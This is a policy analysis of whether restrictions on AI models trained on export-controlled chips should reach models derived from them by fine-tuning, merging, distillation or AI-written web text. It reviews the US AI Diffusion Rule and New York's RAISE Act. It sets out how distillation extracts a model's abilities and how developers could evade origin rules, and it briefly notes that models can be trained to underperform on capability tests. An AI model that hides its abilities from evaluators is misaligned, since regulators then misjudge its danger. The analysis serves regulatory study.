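# Distillation, Fine-Tuning and the Origin of Restricted AI Models

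## Restricted models and the ways their abilities reach other models

A restricted model is an AI model that a law or an international agreement limits because of how its developer made it. The restrictions discussed here apply to models trained on controlled chips, which are AI chips whose sale or use is limited by an export rule or an agreement. Other developers can use a restricted model to make new models with its abilities, often on hardware that no rule covers. Whoever writes the restriction has to decide whether it also covers these new models, and enforcers have to be able to recognise them.

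Proposed AI agreements start with hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that had not shown that they comply with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines a covered cluster as any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, and separately limits the computation anyone may use to train an existing model further. A developer who stays below both limits could still turn an old model into a new one. The United States went beyond hardware in January 2025 with a rule that put the weights of the most heavily trained closed models under export control,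 according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

Some existing AI models are candidates for restriction based on their origin. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic analysis from November 2026, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published files of six Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence. The traces show which kind of chip generated a model's starting values. They suggest, but do not prove, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips, and they do not show where the chips were located or whether anyone broke the law. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an August 2026 article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the San Francisco legal-AI company Harvey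 had built its first in-house model, Tenet, on top of K3. Anyone writing a rule to restrict K3 would have to decide how it applies to Tenet.

### Weights and training compute

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the design that determines how those numbers turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next. The finished weights hold everything training produced, and they fit in a file. Anyone with that file and enough memory can run the model, even on chips quite different from those used to train it.

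Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token. Unemployment Labs used this formula to estimate that training Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips would have taken about 2,000 to 3,000 of them for two to three months.

The same formula shows why copies of a model are hard to control by restricting chips. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Training the finished model on another 20 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18, a millionth as many. A single chip with enough memory that sustained 10^14 operations a second would finish the extra training in about 17 hours.

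### Copying the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. A developer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, such as legal memoranda, and the training procedure adjusts the weights. The new model keeps the original's architecture and usually its vocabulary. Most of its weights stay close to their old values, and it keeps most of the original's abilities. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so the original must be open-weight (meaning that anyone can download it), somebody must have leaked or stolen the weights, or the original's maker must run the fine-tuning on a customer's behalf. When Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's weights, Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations would then be able to host and modify the model themselves.

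Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits and involves no new training. A model with a trillion weights shrinks from 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight to half a terabyte at 4. The process requires the original file. The quantised model behaves much like the original, but a byte-by-byte comparison of the two files would find no match.

Merging combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest form, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in two parent models, λa + (1 − λ)b, where λ sets the mix. The parents must share an architecture, and usually both must be fine-tuned versions of the same base, since otherwise weights in the same position have different functions. Merging requires both parents' weight files but almost no computation. It can also make a rule based on a model's origin hard to apply. Suppose two developers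 fine-tune the same unrestricted base, one of them on controlled chips, and a third developer averages the results. Half of the merged model's adjustments then come from controlled chips, but its base does not. Models with mixed origins exist in practice, though not necessarily through merging. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is based on weights from the older Hopper generation of Nvidia chips but contains a small part that matches Blackwell.

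### Copying the behaviour

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and different starting weights, and it doesn't need to copy any of the teacher's weights. According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilă and colleagues introduced the method in 2006 to compress large models into small ones by training a small classifier on synthetic data from its teachers. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues had the student imitate the teacher's full output probabilities instead.

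From the teacher's probabilities, the student learns how the teacher rated the alternatives at every position, as well as which token it chose. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Here it is about 0.18, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it towards zero. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that the student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities and that the two models must share a vocabulary. Most leading models do not expose the scores behind those probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

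Distillation from text alone requires much less. A developer only needs to send questions to the teacher and keep the answers, usually through an API, the interface by which a company sells access to its model. *SODA* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to collect prompts x and the teacher's answers y, then adjust the student to minimise −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. In the example above, if the teacher produces the first token, the student's loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and the student gets no information about the other two tokens.

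Over many answers to the same prompt, however, the average of this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Both procedures therefore train the student towards the same target. Hiding a model's probabilities makes distillation slower and noisier but does not stop it.

Answers that show the teacher model's reasoning are more useful to a student model than conclusions alone. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes recent work that trains students on such reasoning traces to improve their reasoning. This training does not always require much text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1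 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power, as AsiaOne also reports. The Shanghai team started from a capable model with 72 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already paid to train.

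Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. Distillation from text produces such data, which can remain available long after the project that made it ends. Once someone publishes a collection of answers, any developer can download it and train on it, without access to the teacher and perhaps without knowing which model wrote which lines. The student learns whatever the teacher's text conveys, along with what it learns from the rest of the collection, and the two can be hard to separate. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other models, X-Coder, a programming model trained on text that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote in reply to prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini.

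### Models A to E

Five hypothetical models illustrate the differences. A developer in a state outside the agreement trains model A on controlled chips, and the agreement restricts A. Four other developers then each make a model on chips that no rule covers and offer it for sale in member states.

| Model | How its developer makes it | What it takes from A | Access to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fine-tunes A's weights | Architecture, most of the numerical structure, most abilities | A's weights |
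| C | Trains an unrelated base on A's answers | Behaviour that the answers display | Ability to query A |
| D | Trains on a public dataset that A partly wrote | Whatever A's share of the text conveys | None |
| E | Distils C | Whatever C learned from A and passes on | None |

All four are descendants of A. A descendant is any model that inherits weights or learned behaviour from another, through any number of steps. A model's lineage is the record of which models it descends from, and how. E descends from A through C, but E's developer may know only about C. D's developer may not know that A exists. The developers of B and C almost certainly know what they used.

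If A is open-weight, anyone can make B. Anyone can also run A privately to make C, using A's full output probabilities if they like, and A's maker will never see the queries. If A's maker keeps the weights private, only that company, a partner or someone who steals the weights can make B, and C's developer needs an account to query A.

Chains like the one that ends in E seem to form easily. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry, according to which a few laboratories extracted abilities from American models, and those abilities then spread to other laboratories through published techniques and open-weight releases. Controls that target named companies cannot easily stop abilities from spreading this way.

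### Inward and outward transfer

Abilities can transfer into or out of an agreement's member states. In inward transfer, a restricted model's abilities reach those states' markets through a student model with a clean record, as they would through B, C, D and E. In outward transfer, a developer short of chips draws on models that others trained elsewhere.

Cursor's launch of Composer 2 in March 2026 suggests how inward transfer might look to a buyer. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, published a blog post that described the model's training at length but did not name its base model. Within a day, a developer found an identifier in the API logs showing that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary. The parallel with B is loose, because K2.5 predates Moonshot's Blackwell-marked models, but the discovery depended on a label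 that a company trying to evade a restriction would have removed. Cursor was not unusual in using a Chinese model. A US House of Representatives report found them at Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers of outward transfer, Moon (2026) reported in September in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Beijing has made a similar accusation against American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, AsiaOne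 reports.

A model can be involved in both kinds of transfer. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to banned Nvidia chips, probably for training, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If he is right about the distillation, K3, the parent of Harvey's Tenet, is also a student of Fable.

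Most of the public evidence about illicit distillation comes from outward transfer, and only part of it applies to inward transfer. The evidence about how developers collect answers, how many they need and what a student gains applies to both. The evidence about who did it applies less well to inward transfer, because much of it comes from the teacher's owner, which in outward transfer is the injured party. That owner holds the account records, can add a watermark (a statistical pattern in the model's outputs that allows someone to recognise them later), and has a strong incentive to pass what it finds to its government. Just Security describes a bill in Congress that would set up a confidential channel for such reports, and observes that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were the targets. Owners can also defend their models. The Business Times' *US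 chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who blames increasingly effective safeguards at American companies for part of the delay to the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI.

An enforcer can't count on the maker of A for any of this. That company may lose nothing when C's developer queries A. It may even earn fees from the queries and be glad to see A's abilities reach markets that are closed to A. Its records are in a state outside the agreement. It has no reason to add a watermark that would help inspectors, and it can refuse them an account or give them a different version of A than the one used to train C.

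The remaining tests work without the owner's help but still need output from A. The method of Rawat and colleagues uses no account records. It measures how much more probable a candidate teacher's answers are under the suspect student than under a reference model, which is an earlier or related version of the student. For seven real models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the test identified the right teacher every time when it had R1's reasoning traces, but never when it had only R1's final answers. An auditor without access to A could not run the test, and one who saw only A's final answers would probably learn nothing from it. If A is open-weight, the auditor can download it and generate the traces, so a published model like Kimi K3 is much easier to investigate as a possible teacher than one that stays on its maker's servers.

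## Deciding which descendants a restriction should reach

The purpose of a restriction determines whether an enforcer needs to investigate models like C, D and E. An agreement might restrict model A to deny its maker a market, to limit the spread of dangerous abilities, or to discourage developers from getting around the chip controls. Each purpose leads to a different answer about A's descendants, so a drafter should settle the purpose before writing any definition.

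### What the restriction is for

**Denying a market.** States that join the agreement accept limits on their own developers. If a developer outside the agreement could train a model, A, on controlled chips and still sell it to members, staying outside would be profitable. Closing member markets to A reduces that profit. For this purpose, a descendant of A matters if selling it benefits A's maker. Sales of a descendant, B, do so if B's developer pays A's maker for a licence. If A is free to download, its maker may benefit indirectly, for example by gaining customers for its paid services.

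C's developer may have paid A's maker for queries, but probably not much. If it collected 10,750 answers, the size of the Shanghai project's dataset, at 2,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the whole set would cost $215. A hundred times as many answers would bring A's maker only $21,500, so keeping C out of member markets would barely hurt A's maker. A's maker earns nothing from D and E. A drafter could take the broader view that members should keep out any value that controlled chips created, whoever sells it. C would then count too, but a regulator would have to work out how much of C's value came from A.

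**Limiting dangerous abilities.** If A can help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, members will want to stop that ability from spreading. It then doesn't matter who earned money from a descendant or who knew about its origins. D is as dangerous as C if it can do the same things. A descendant can be more dangerous than its parent, because a developer who collects A's answers can leave out the refusals. Just Security warns that abilities extracted from American models end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems without their safety constraints.

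**Deterring evasion.** Chip controls become much less effective if a developer can move A's abilities into a model with a clean record. A rule can deter only people who know it applies to them, so it can influence the developers of B and C, and sometimes E's. Penalising D's developer changes nobody's behaviour unless that developer deliberately avoided asking who wrote its data. The American response to distillation has a similar aim. Just Security reads the White House memo and the bill in Congress as attempts to change developers' behaviour, not only to punish them.

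### Whether measured abilities should decide

If the concern is danger, it would seem better to test every model and restrict the ones that can do dangerous things than to restrict models by origin. Suppose a developer trained model F from scratch on permitted chips, without any text from A, and F can design the same pathogens as A. A rule based on origin would not cover F, but it might restrict a version of B that drafts contracts and has lost A's knowledge of biology.

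This argument is right about what makes a model dangerous, but it works only if a regulator can observe abilities, and in practice the regulator sees test scores. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers asked in the wrong way, or that the developer trained the model to do badly on such questions. Testers also cannot test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

Parentage helps a regulator interpret the score. Suppose a test finds the ability in 80% of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. Before testing, the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a fine-tuned copy of A has the ability, and a 5% chance that an unrelated model does. The test then finds the ability in neither model. For the unrelated model, the chance falls to about 1%. For the copy of A, it falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or about 64%, so the clean result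 is reassuring only for the unrelated model.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a developer knows which model it is starting from long before there is anything to test. A regulator can therefore use lineage to decide which models need testing before release, and how thoroughly. For dangerous abilities, it seems right to use lineage only for this purpose and to decide what happens to each model based on its test results.

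However, an ability test can't replace an origin rule that has other purposes. If A turned out to be harmless, its maker could sell it in member states regardless of which chips had trained it, and staying outside the agreement would be profitable again.

### Four possible rules

A drafter can choose among roughly four rules. The table shows which of the hypothetical models each would cover.

| Rule | B (fine-tuned from A) | C (distilled from A) | D (trained on data A partly wrote) | E (distilled from C) |
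|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-only | No | No | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights and knowing distillation | Yes | Yes | No, if its developer acted in good faith | Only if its developer knew that C came from A |
| Any trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model-only rule restricts A and leaves all four descendants unrestricted. Its advantage is certainty, because anyone can compare a file with A's file, and a company like Harvey, with a product built on Kimi K3, would know that the product was legal. Just Security notes that blocking sanctions on Chinese laboratories would raise hard questions for American firms that have built on those laboratories' models.

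But a model-only rule is easy to evade. A's maker could fine-tune A for 17 hours on one chip, as in the earlier example, and sell the result under another name. Defenders can reply that the rule should treat quantised and lightly modified versions as A itself. That would help, but the drafter would then have to say how much modification makes a new model, and would be close to writing a weights rule.

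A weights rule covers B and any quantised or merged model that contains A's weights. It doesn't cover C, D or E. The case for stopping here is that developers can pick up A's sentences from the web without noticing, but not A's weights, so the rule would reach hardly any innocent developers apart from those who download a mislabelled copy.

A weights rule gives evaders a reason to distil, since C's developer may sell much of what B's developer may not. Distillation is harder than fine-tuning, though, and loses some of A's abilities. If the loss is large, the rule will still deter a good deal of evasion, but it will achieve little if C ends up nearly as good as B. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on measurements of how much ability passes to a student model.

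Repeated merging can also dilute B's weights. If a developer merges B with an unrestricted relative in equal parts, and others do the same with each result, B's share halves every time. After ten merges it is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. A weights rule without a lower limit still covers the tenth model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, in which Unemployment Labs found a small part that matches Blackwell chips, is a real product that raises the same question of whether a small part should be enough for a restriction to apply.

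A rule that also covers knowing distillation reaches B and C. It does not reach D if D's developer downloaded a public dataset in good faith, or E if E's developer did not know where C came from. The rule places the burden on people who could have chosen otherwise and who are likely to hold records of how they got access to A.

However, such a rule rewards ignorance. C's developer could pay a contractor for "reasoning data" and never ask which model wrote it. Two provisions would help. A drafter can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which in practice obliges developers to ask their suppliers. A regulator can also publish a list of the models it has found to be restricted. Once C is on that list, anyone who distils C does so knowingly. The restriction then moves down the chain one listed model at a time, and developers have notice before it applies to them.

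Even with both provisions, D and an early version of E could be sold legally with abilities that came from A. Members can accept this if their policy is one of market denial or deterrence, but if the abilities are dangerous, they would have to test D and E directly.

An any-trace rule covers every model that learned anything from A's outputs, including all four descendants. Its supporters can point out that abilities pass from model to model regardless of what anyone knew. The rule requires no proof of a developer's state of mind, and developers can't avoid it by adding intermediaries. If A's abilities were dangerous enough, such a strict rule might seem proportionate. The problem is that it would also cover many other models.

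### Descent through web text

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the web, and models now write a good deal of that text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran two AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for each detector's estimated error rate. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

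A developer could reduce but not eliminate its exposure by preferring well-known sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most central domains contain such text, compared with 27.5% on the least central.

Other estimates are lower. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages, which came from 49 Common Crawl snapshots, according to Pew's *Methodology*. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages from July 2026, and on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. These are the shares that one detector flagged, and Pew did not correct them for the detector's errors. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) used a stricter criterion and counted only sites that models had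 mostly written. These made up 4.3% of 10,479 random sites from 2020 to 2025, but about 10% of the sites that Bing returned for a set of how-to searches.

None of these studies identifies which model wrote a page, and they count pages or sites rather than words, so they can't show how much of any model's training text came from A. An any-trace rule, though, would reach a model trained on even one page written by A.

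Suppose A wrote one in every million tokens on the web. A developer that trains on 20 trillion tokens of web text would then take in about 20 million tokens of A's writing. That is as much text as the fine-tuning run in the earlier example used, but only 0.0001% of this developer's training text. A threshold of, say, 10 million tokens would cover the developer's model, while a threshold of 0.1% of the training text would not.

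The problem grows with each generation, because text generated by descendants is published too. If each model in a chain takes 1% of its training text from the model before it, the original model's contribution after three steps is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in a million. An any-trace rule still gives the last model in the chain the same legal status as the first.

Within one round of training, the rule would also cover the member states' own new models, since their developers train on the same web text. Those developers could avoid this only by training on text from before A's release. If the agreement restricted A some months after its release, A's text would already have spread.

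Some models misname their developer, which hints at this mixing. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirect questions about their identity, in 90 or 120 conversations each. Individual models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations, mostly saying they came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States and Mistral in France, so the confusion is not limited to models from Chinese developers.

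Asking a model what it is doesn't settle its origin either. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked each of 25 models ten times to identify itself, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, all ten times. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

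A false name is weak evidence of distillation. A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from conversations that people post online, and some of Krishna and Jain's prompts used role play, which encourages a model to make things up. They describe their results as correlative. A correct name is equally weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 claimed a false identity in 61% of conversations and its successor K2.6 in 11%, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 74% to 14% between versions. Krishna and Jain suggest that better identity training may explain the drop. If so, a developer can correct the name without removing anything else the model learned.

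Researchers who need models that weren't distilled from others have trouble finding them. Rawat and colleagues write that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. For their controlled experiments, they mainly paired models from different American companies, whose terms restrict distillation by competitors. They added Alibaba's Qwen models for breadth, but acknowledged that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for those models.

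Defenders of an any-trace rule can reply that it only needs a sensible cut-off. The rule could stop after a fixed number of steps, but a developer can always add a step, as the chain from A through C to E shows. It could instead set a minimum share of A's text, but nobody can currently measure that share in a web crawl. Even for AI text of every kind, Visokay and colleagues found 24% and Pew found 10%, although they used the same archive and had a detector in common.

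A more workable cut-off depends on how the developer got the text. The rule could exempt text from a general crawl and cover text that someone requested from A or took from a dataset whose documentation names A. D's developer would then be covered only if its dataset's documentation named A. This restates the knowing-distillation rule. Knowledge seems to be the only limit that both stops the chain and lets developers tell whether they have complied.

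### The Montreal Protocol precedent

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances such as CFCs, once faced a similar choice. UNEP's *Article 4*, on trade with non-parties, provides for import bans on listed products that contain the substances. It also required the parties to determine by 1 January 1994 whether they could feasibly ban or restrict products "produced with, but not containing" them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. The treaty's expert panel advised against doing so in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). Most such goods kept little or no residue, no agreed threshold defined "made with", and factory inspections would need the cooperation of exporters and their governments. Virtually every product in trade might have a component that fell under the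 ban. A ban would also achieve little, because almost all countries with export potential had already joined the treaty, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993). The parties agreed, and UNEP's *Decision V/17*, dated 19 November 1993 in InforMEA's *Decision V/17* (1993), declares a ban "not feasible" "at this stage".

Model D fits this precedent closely. It has no reliably detectable residue, there is no threshold, and nearly every competing product has the same problem. B does not, because it contains A's weights and so resembles the goods that contained CFCs. C falls in between. The panel knew of no study showing that inspectors could recognise a solvent's past use from a chemical fingerprint, whereas Rawat and colleagues have identified the teachers of real student models, at least when they had the teachers' reasoning traces. The comparison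 also fails because the harms differ. An electronic part does no further damage to the ozone layer after it leaves the factory, so an import ban would mainly have put pressure on the remaining non-parties, but a student model brings the ability itself into the member state. Major developers may well also remain outside an AI agreement, in which case its members would have more to gain from a ban than the Protocol's parties had in 1993.

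Parts of the ozone regime would transfer well to an AI agreement. Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party that they find in full compliance, and an AI agreement could likewise exempt descendants from outside developers who open their training records. National law could also go further than the treaty did. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) banned the sale of certain products "containing or produced with CFCs". A government can enforce a ban on particular products even where a ban on the whole category would fail, and a regulator could similarly list C by name. The parties also asked their panel to review the import question at regular intervals. Members of an AI agreement could leave models like D and E outside the rule at first and review that decision regularly as tests of descent improve.

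## How existing rules define a covered descendant

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that controlled AI models partly because of the chips used to train them, and it dropped the rule in May. New York passed a law that covered distilled models, then removed that part three months after the governor signed it. The European Union has a test for when a modified model counts as a new one, and several developers define descendants in their licences. Most of these texts weren't written to keep a restricted model out of a market, so a drafter can't simply copy them. Applying them to models B to E shows which descendants each wording covers.

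To apply the thresholds, suppose A's maker used 2 × 10^26 operations to train A and keeps its weights private. C's developer starts from the model in the first section's example, which has 50 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added model weights to the US export control list in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance and left room for better measures later. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold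 at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the control applied to no existing model.

The Bureau claimed authority over weights trained abroad through a foreign direct product rule. Foreign factories make many advanced chips with US technology, and an older rule already placed those chips under US authority. The new provision treated a data centre as a "plant", its chips and servers as "major components" of the plant, and a model's weights as the plant's product, so weights trained on controlled chips were controlled too. Model A would have come under the rule this way. The provision applied to weights headed anywhere in the world and, unlike the equivalent provision for chips, did not require the Bureau to show that anyone knew their destination.

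**Fine-tuned models.** The rule clearly covered B. A note, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the provision to foreign-made models modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The Bureau explained that further training on uncontrolled chips would not change a model's status. The note set no minimum amount of modification, so it would also have applied if A's maker sold a copy of A after 17 hours of fine-tuning on one chip. It did not mention merging, although "other techniques" could include it.

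**Models built on open weights.** If A's maker had published A's weights, the rule would have covered neither A nor most versions of B. The Bureau reasoned that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 operations and that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It also wanted to protect small companies that adapt such models, and gave translation software as an example.

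Under the text that amended the regulations, a closed model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. Some summaries give 10% instead of 25%, but the 10% figure comes from a separate provision on synthetic data.

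It is also unclear what the 25% is a share of. The text refers to operations "defined in Note 2", but Note 2 describes the operations needed to match the best published model. Perkins Coie reads the phrase as 25% of the derived model's total training. For an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, that reading would let a developer add about 6.7 × 10^25. If the 25% is instead a share of the original model's training, the limit is 5 × 10^25. Elsewhere, the rule let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of the original model's training operations.

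For a restriction based on origin, the exemption matters more than the figure. The Diffusion Rule would have exempted the open-weight Kimi K3 regardless of which chips Moonshot had used. Its descendant Tenet would also have been exempt, unless Harvey had done an enormous amount of additional training.

**Distilled models.** Two technical notes determined how the rule treated C. The first counted the operations used in pre-training and all later training towards 10^26, but excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". On its own, this wording would have let the developer of any distilled student avoid the rule by describing A's answers as collected data.

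The second note closed part of that gap. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate the data and, if the teacher's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train the teacher. Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a teacher counted as one model, so a developer could not stay under 10% by spreading its queries across versions of A. If several closed teachers together passed 10%, the developer added the training operations of only the largest.

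C could therefore inherit all of A's 2 × 10^26 operations and come under the control, but only if it passed the 10% test, and ordinary distillation falls far short of that. C's base had already trained on 20 trillion tokens, so C's developer would need about 2.2 trillion tokens of A's answers for them to account for more than 10% of all training. At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost some $22 million. The Shanghai project's dataset, at about 21.5 million tokens, is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the amount needed. Training on the same answers several times would reduce the number of tokens required, since each pass uses more operations, but not by enough to close the gap.

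An official might instead measure the 10% within the distillation stage alone, where every token came from A, and C would then pass easily. The definition of operations counts against this reading because it includes pre-training, but a drafter who reuses the note should state in the text which measure applies.

The note could also cover models with little ability. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^20 operations to train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of A's unpublished text. Under the note, the model counts as having taken more than 2 × 10^26 operations, over 300,000 times as many, even if it can do little more than summarise emails. The 10% test measures how much of a student's training came from a teacher, not how much ability the student gained.

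Even if C passed the 10% test, it might still have fallen outside the rule if its developer worked abroad. The foreign direct product rule applied only to weights produced with controlled chips, and C's developer used other chips. The note on fine-tuning doesn't cover C either, because C is not a modified version of A. The most likely reading is that the Bureau could count A's training towards C but had no authority over C unless C came from the United States or was produced with controlled chips. To cover foreign student models, a drafter has to state that the rule applies to any model trained on a restricted model's outputs, regardless of where or on which chips it was trained.

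The rule did not stop C's developer from collecting the answers, because the Bureau controlled the location of weights and imposed no new restrictions on access through an API. Approved data centres did have to secure their interfaces against "model extraction attacks", but this was one of several conditions meant to prevent theft of the weights. The API exemption also limited the rule's effect on B, whose developer could have kept the weights at home and sold access to customers anywhere without exporting anything.

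The note would not have covered D, however much of D's data A wrote, because it applied only to data that was not "published". In export law, "published" roughly means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This exemption spared developers who train on web text, but it also gave C's developer an easy way to avoid the note by posting A's answers online before training on them.

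A's operations would count towards E's total if E drew more than 10% of its training from C's unpublished outputs, and C drew more than 10% of its training from A's. The note gave an example of a chain in which one model helps to train two others, which help to train a fourth, and the first model's operations count only once towards the fourth's total. Adding more steps between A and E would not have excluded A's operations, but a single step below 10% would have. Publishing C's weights would also have excluded them, because the note then counted only the operations C used to write the data, which are few.

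None of this depended on what a developer knew. A developer that bought a dataset from a contractor would have had to find out which model wrote it, whether that model's weights were public and how many operations its training took. When the teacher model is closed, usually only its maker knows the number of operations.

**Withdrawal.** Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, and indicated that a replacement would follow. The rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda is titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Bureau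 of Industry and Security, 2025), and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct. No exporter had to classify a distilled model under the notes, so their ambiguities remain untested.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places safety and transparency duties on developers of the largest models. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor signed in December 2025 defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

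This wording covered C more directly than the Diffusion Rule did. It applied regardless of which chips C's developer used, how much of the training data A generated, or whether the data was public. However, three conditions narrowed its coverage.

One was cost, but the text did not specify which costs to count. At an assumed $2 per hour for a chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second, $5 million buys 9 × 10^23 operations, enough to train C on about 3 trillion tokens of A's answers. C falls far short of that if only the distillation stage counts. But the clause referred to the compute cost of the model, and on the same assumptions, C's base cost about $33 million to train. If the developer has to include that cost, C passes the threshold before any training on A's answers.

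A student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have similar capabilities. A developer could therefore argue that no "knowledge distillation" had taken place if the student was as large as A or copied only A's skill at programming. The size requirement also excluded B, which is the same size as A. B could have qualified only under the first part of the definition, with A's training counted as B's own.

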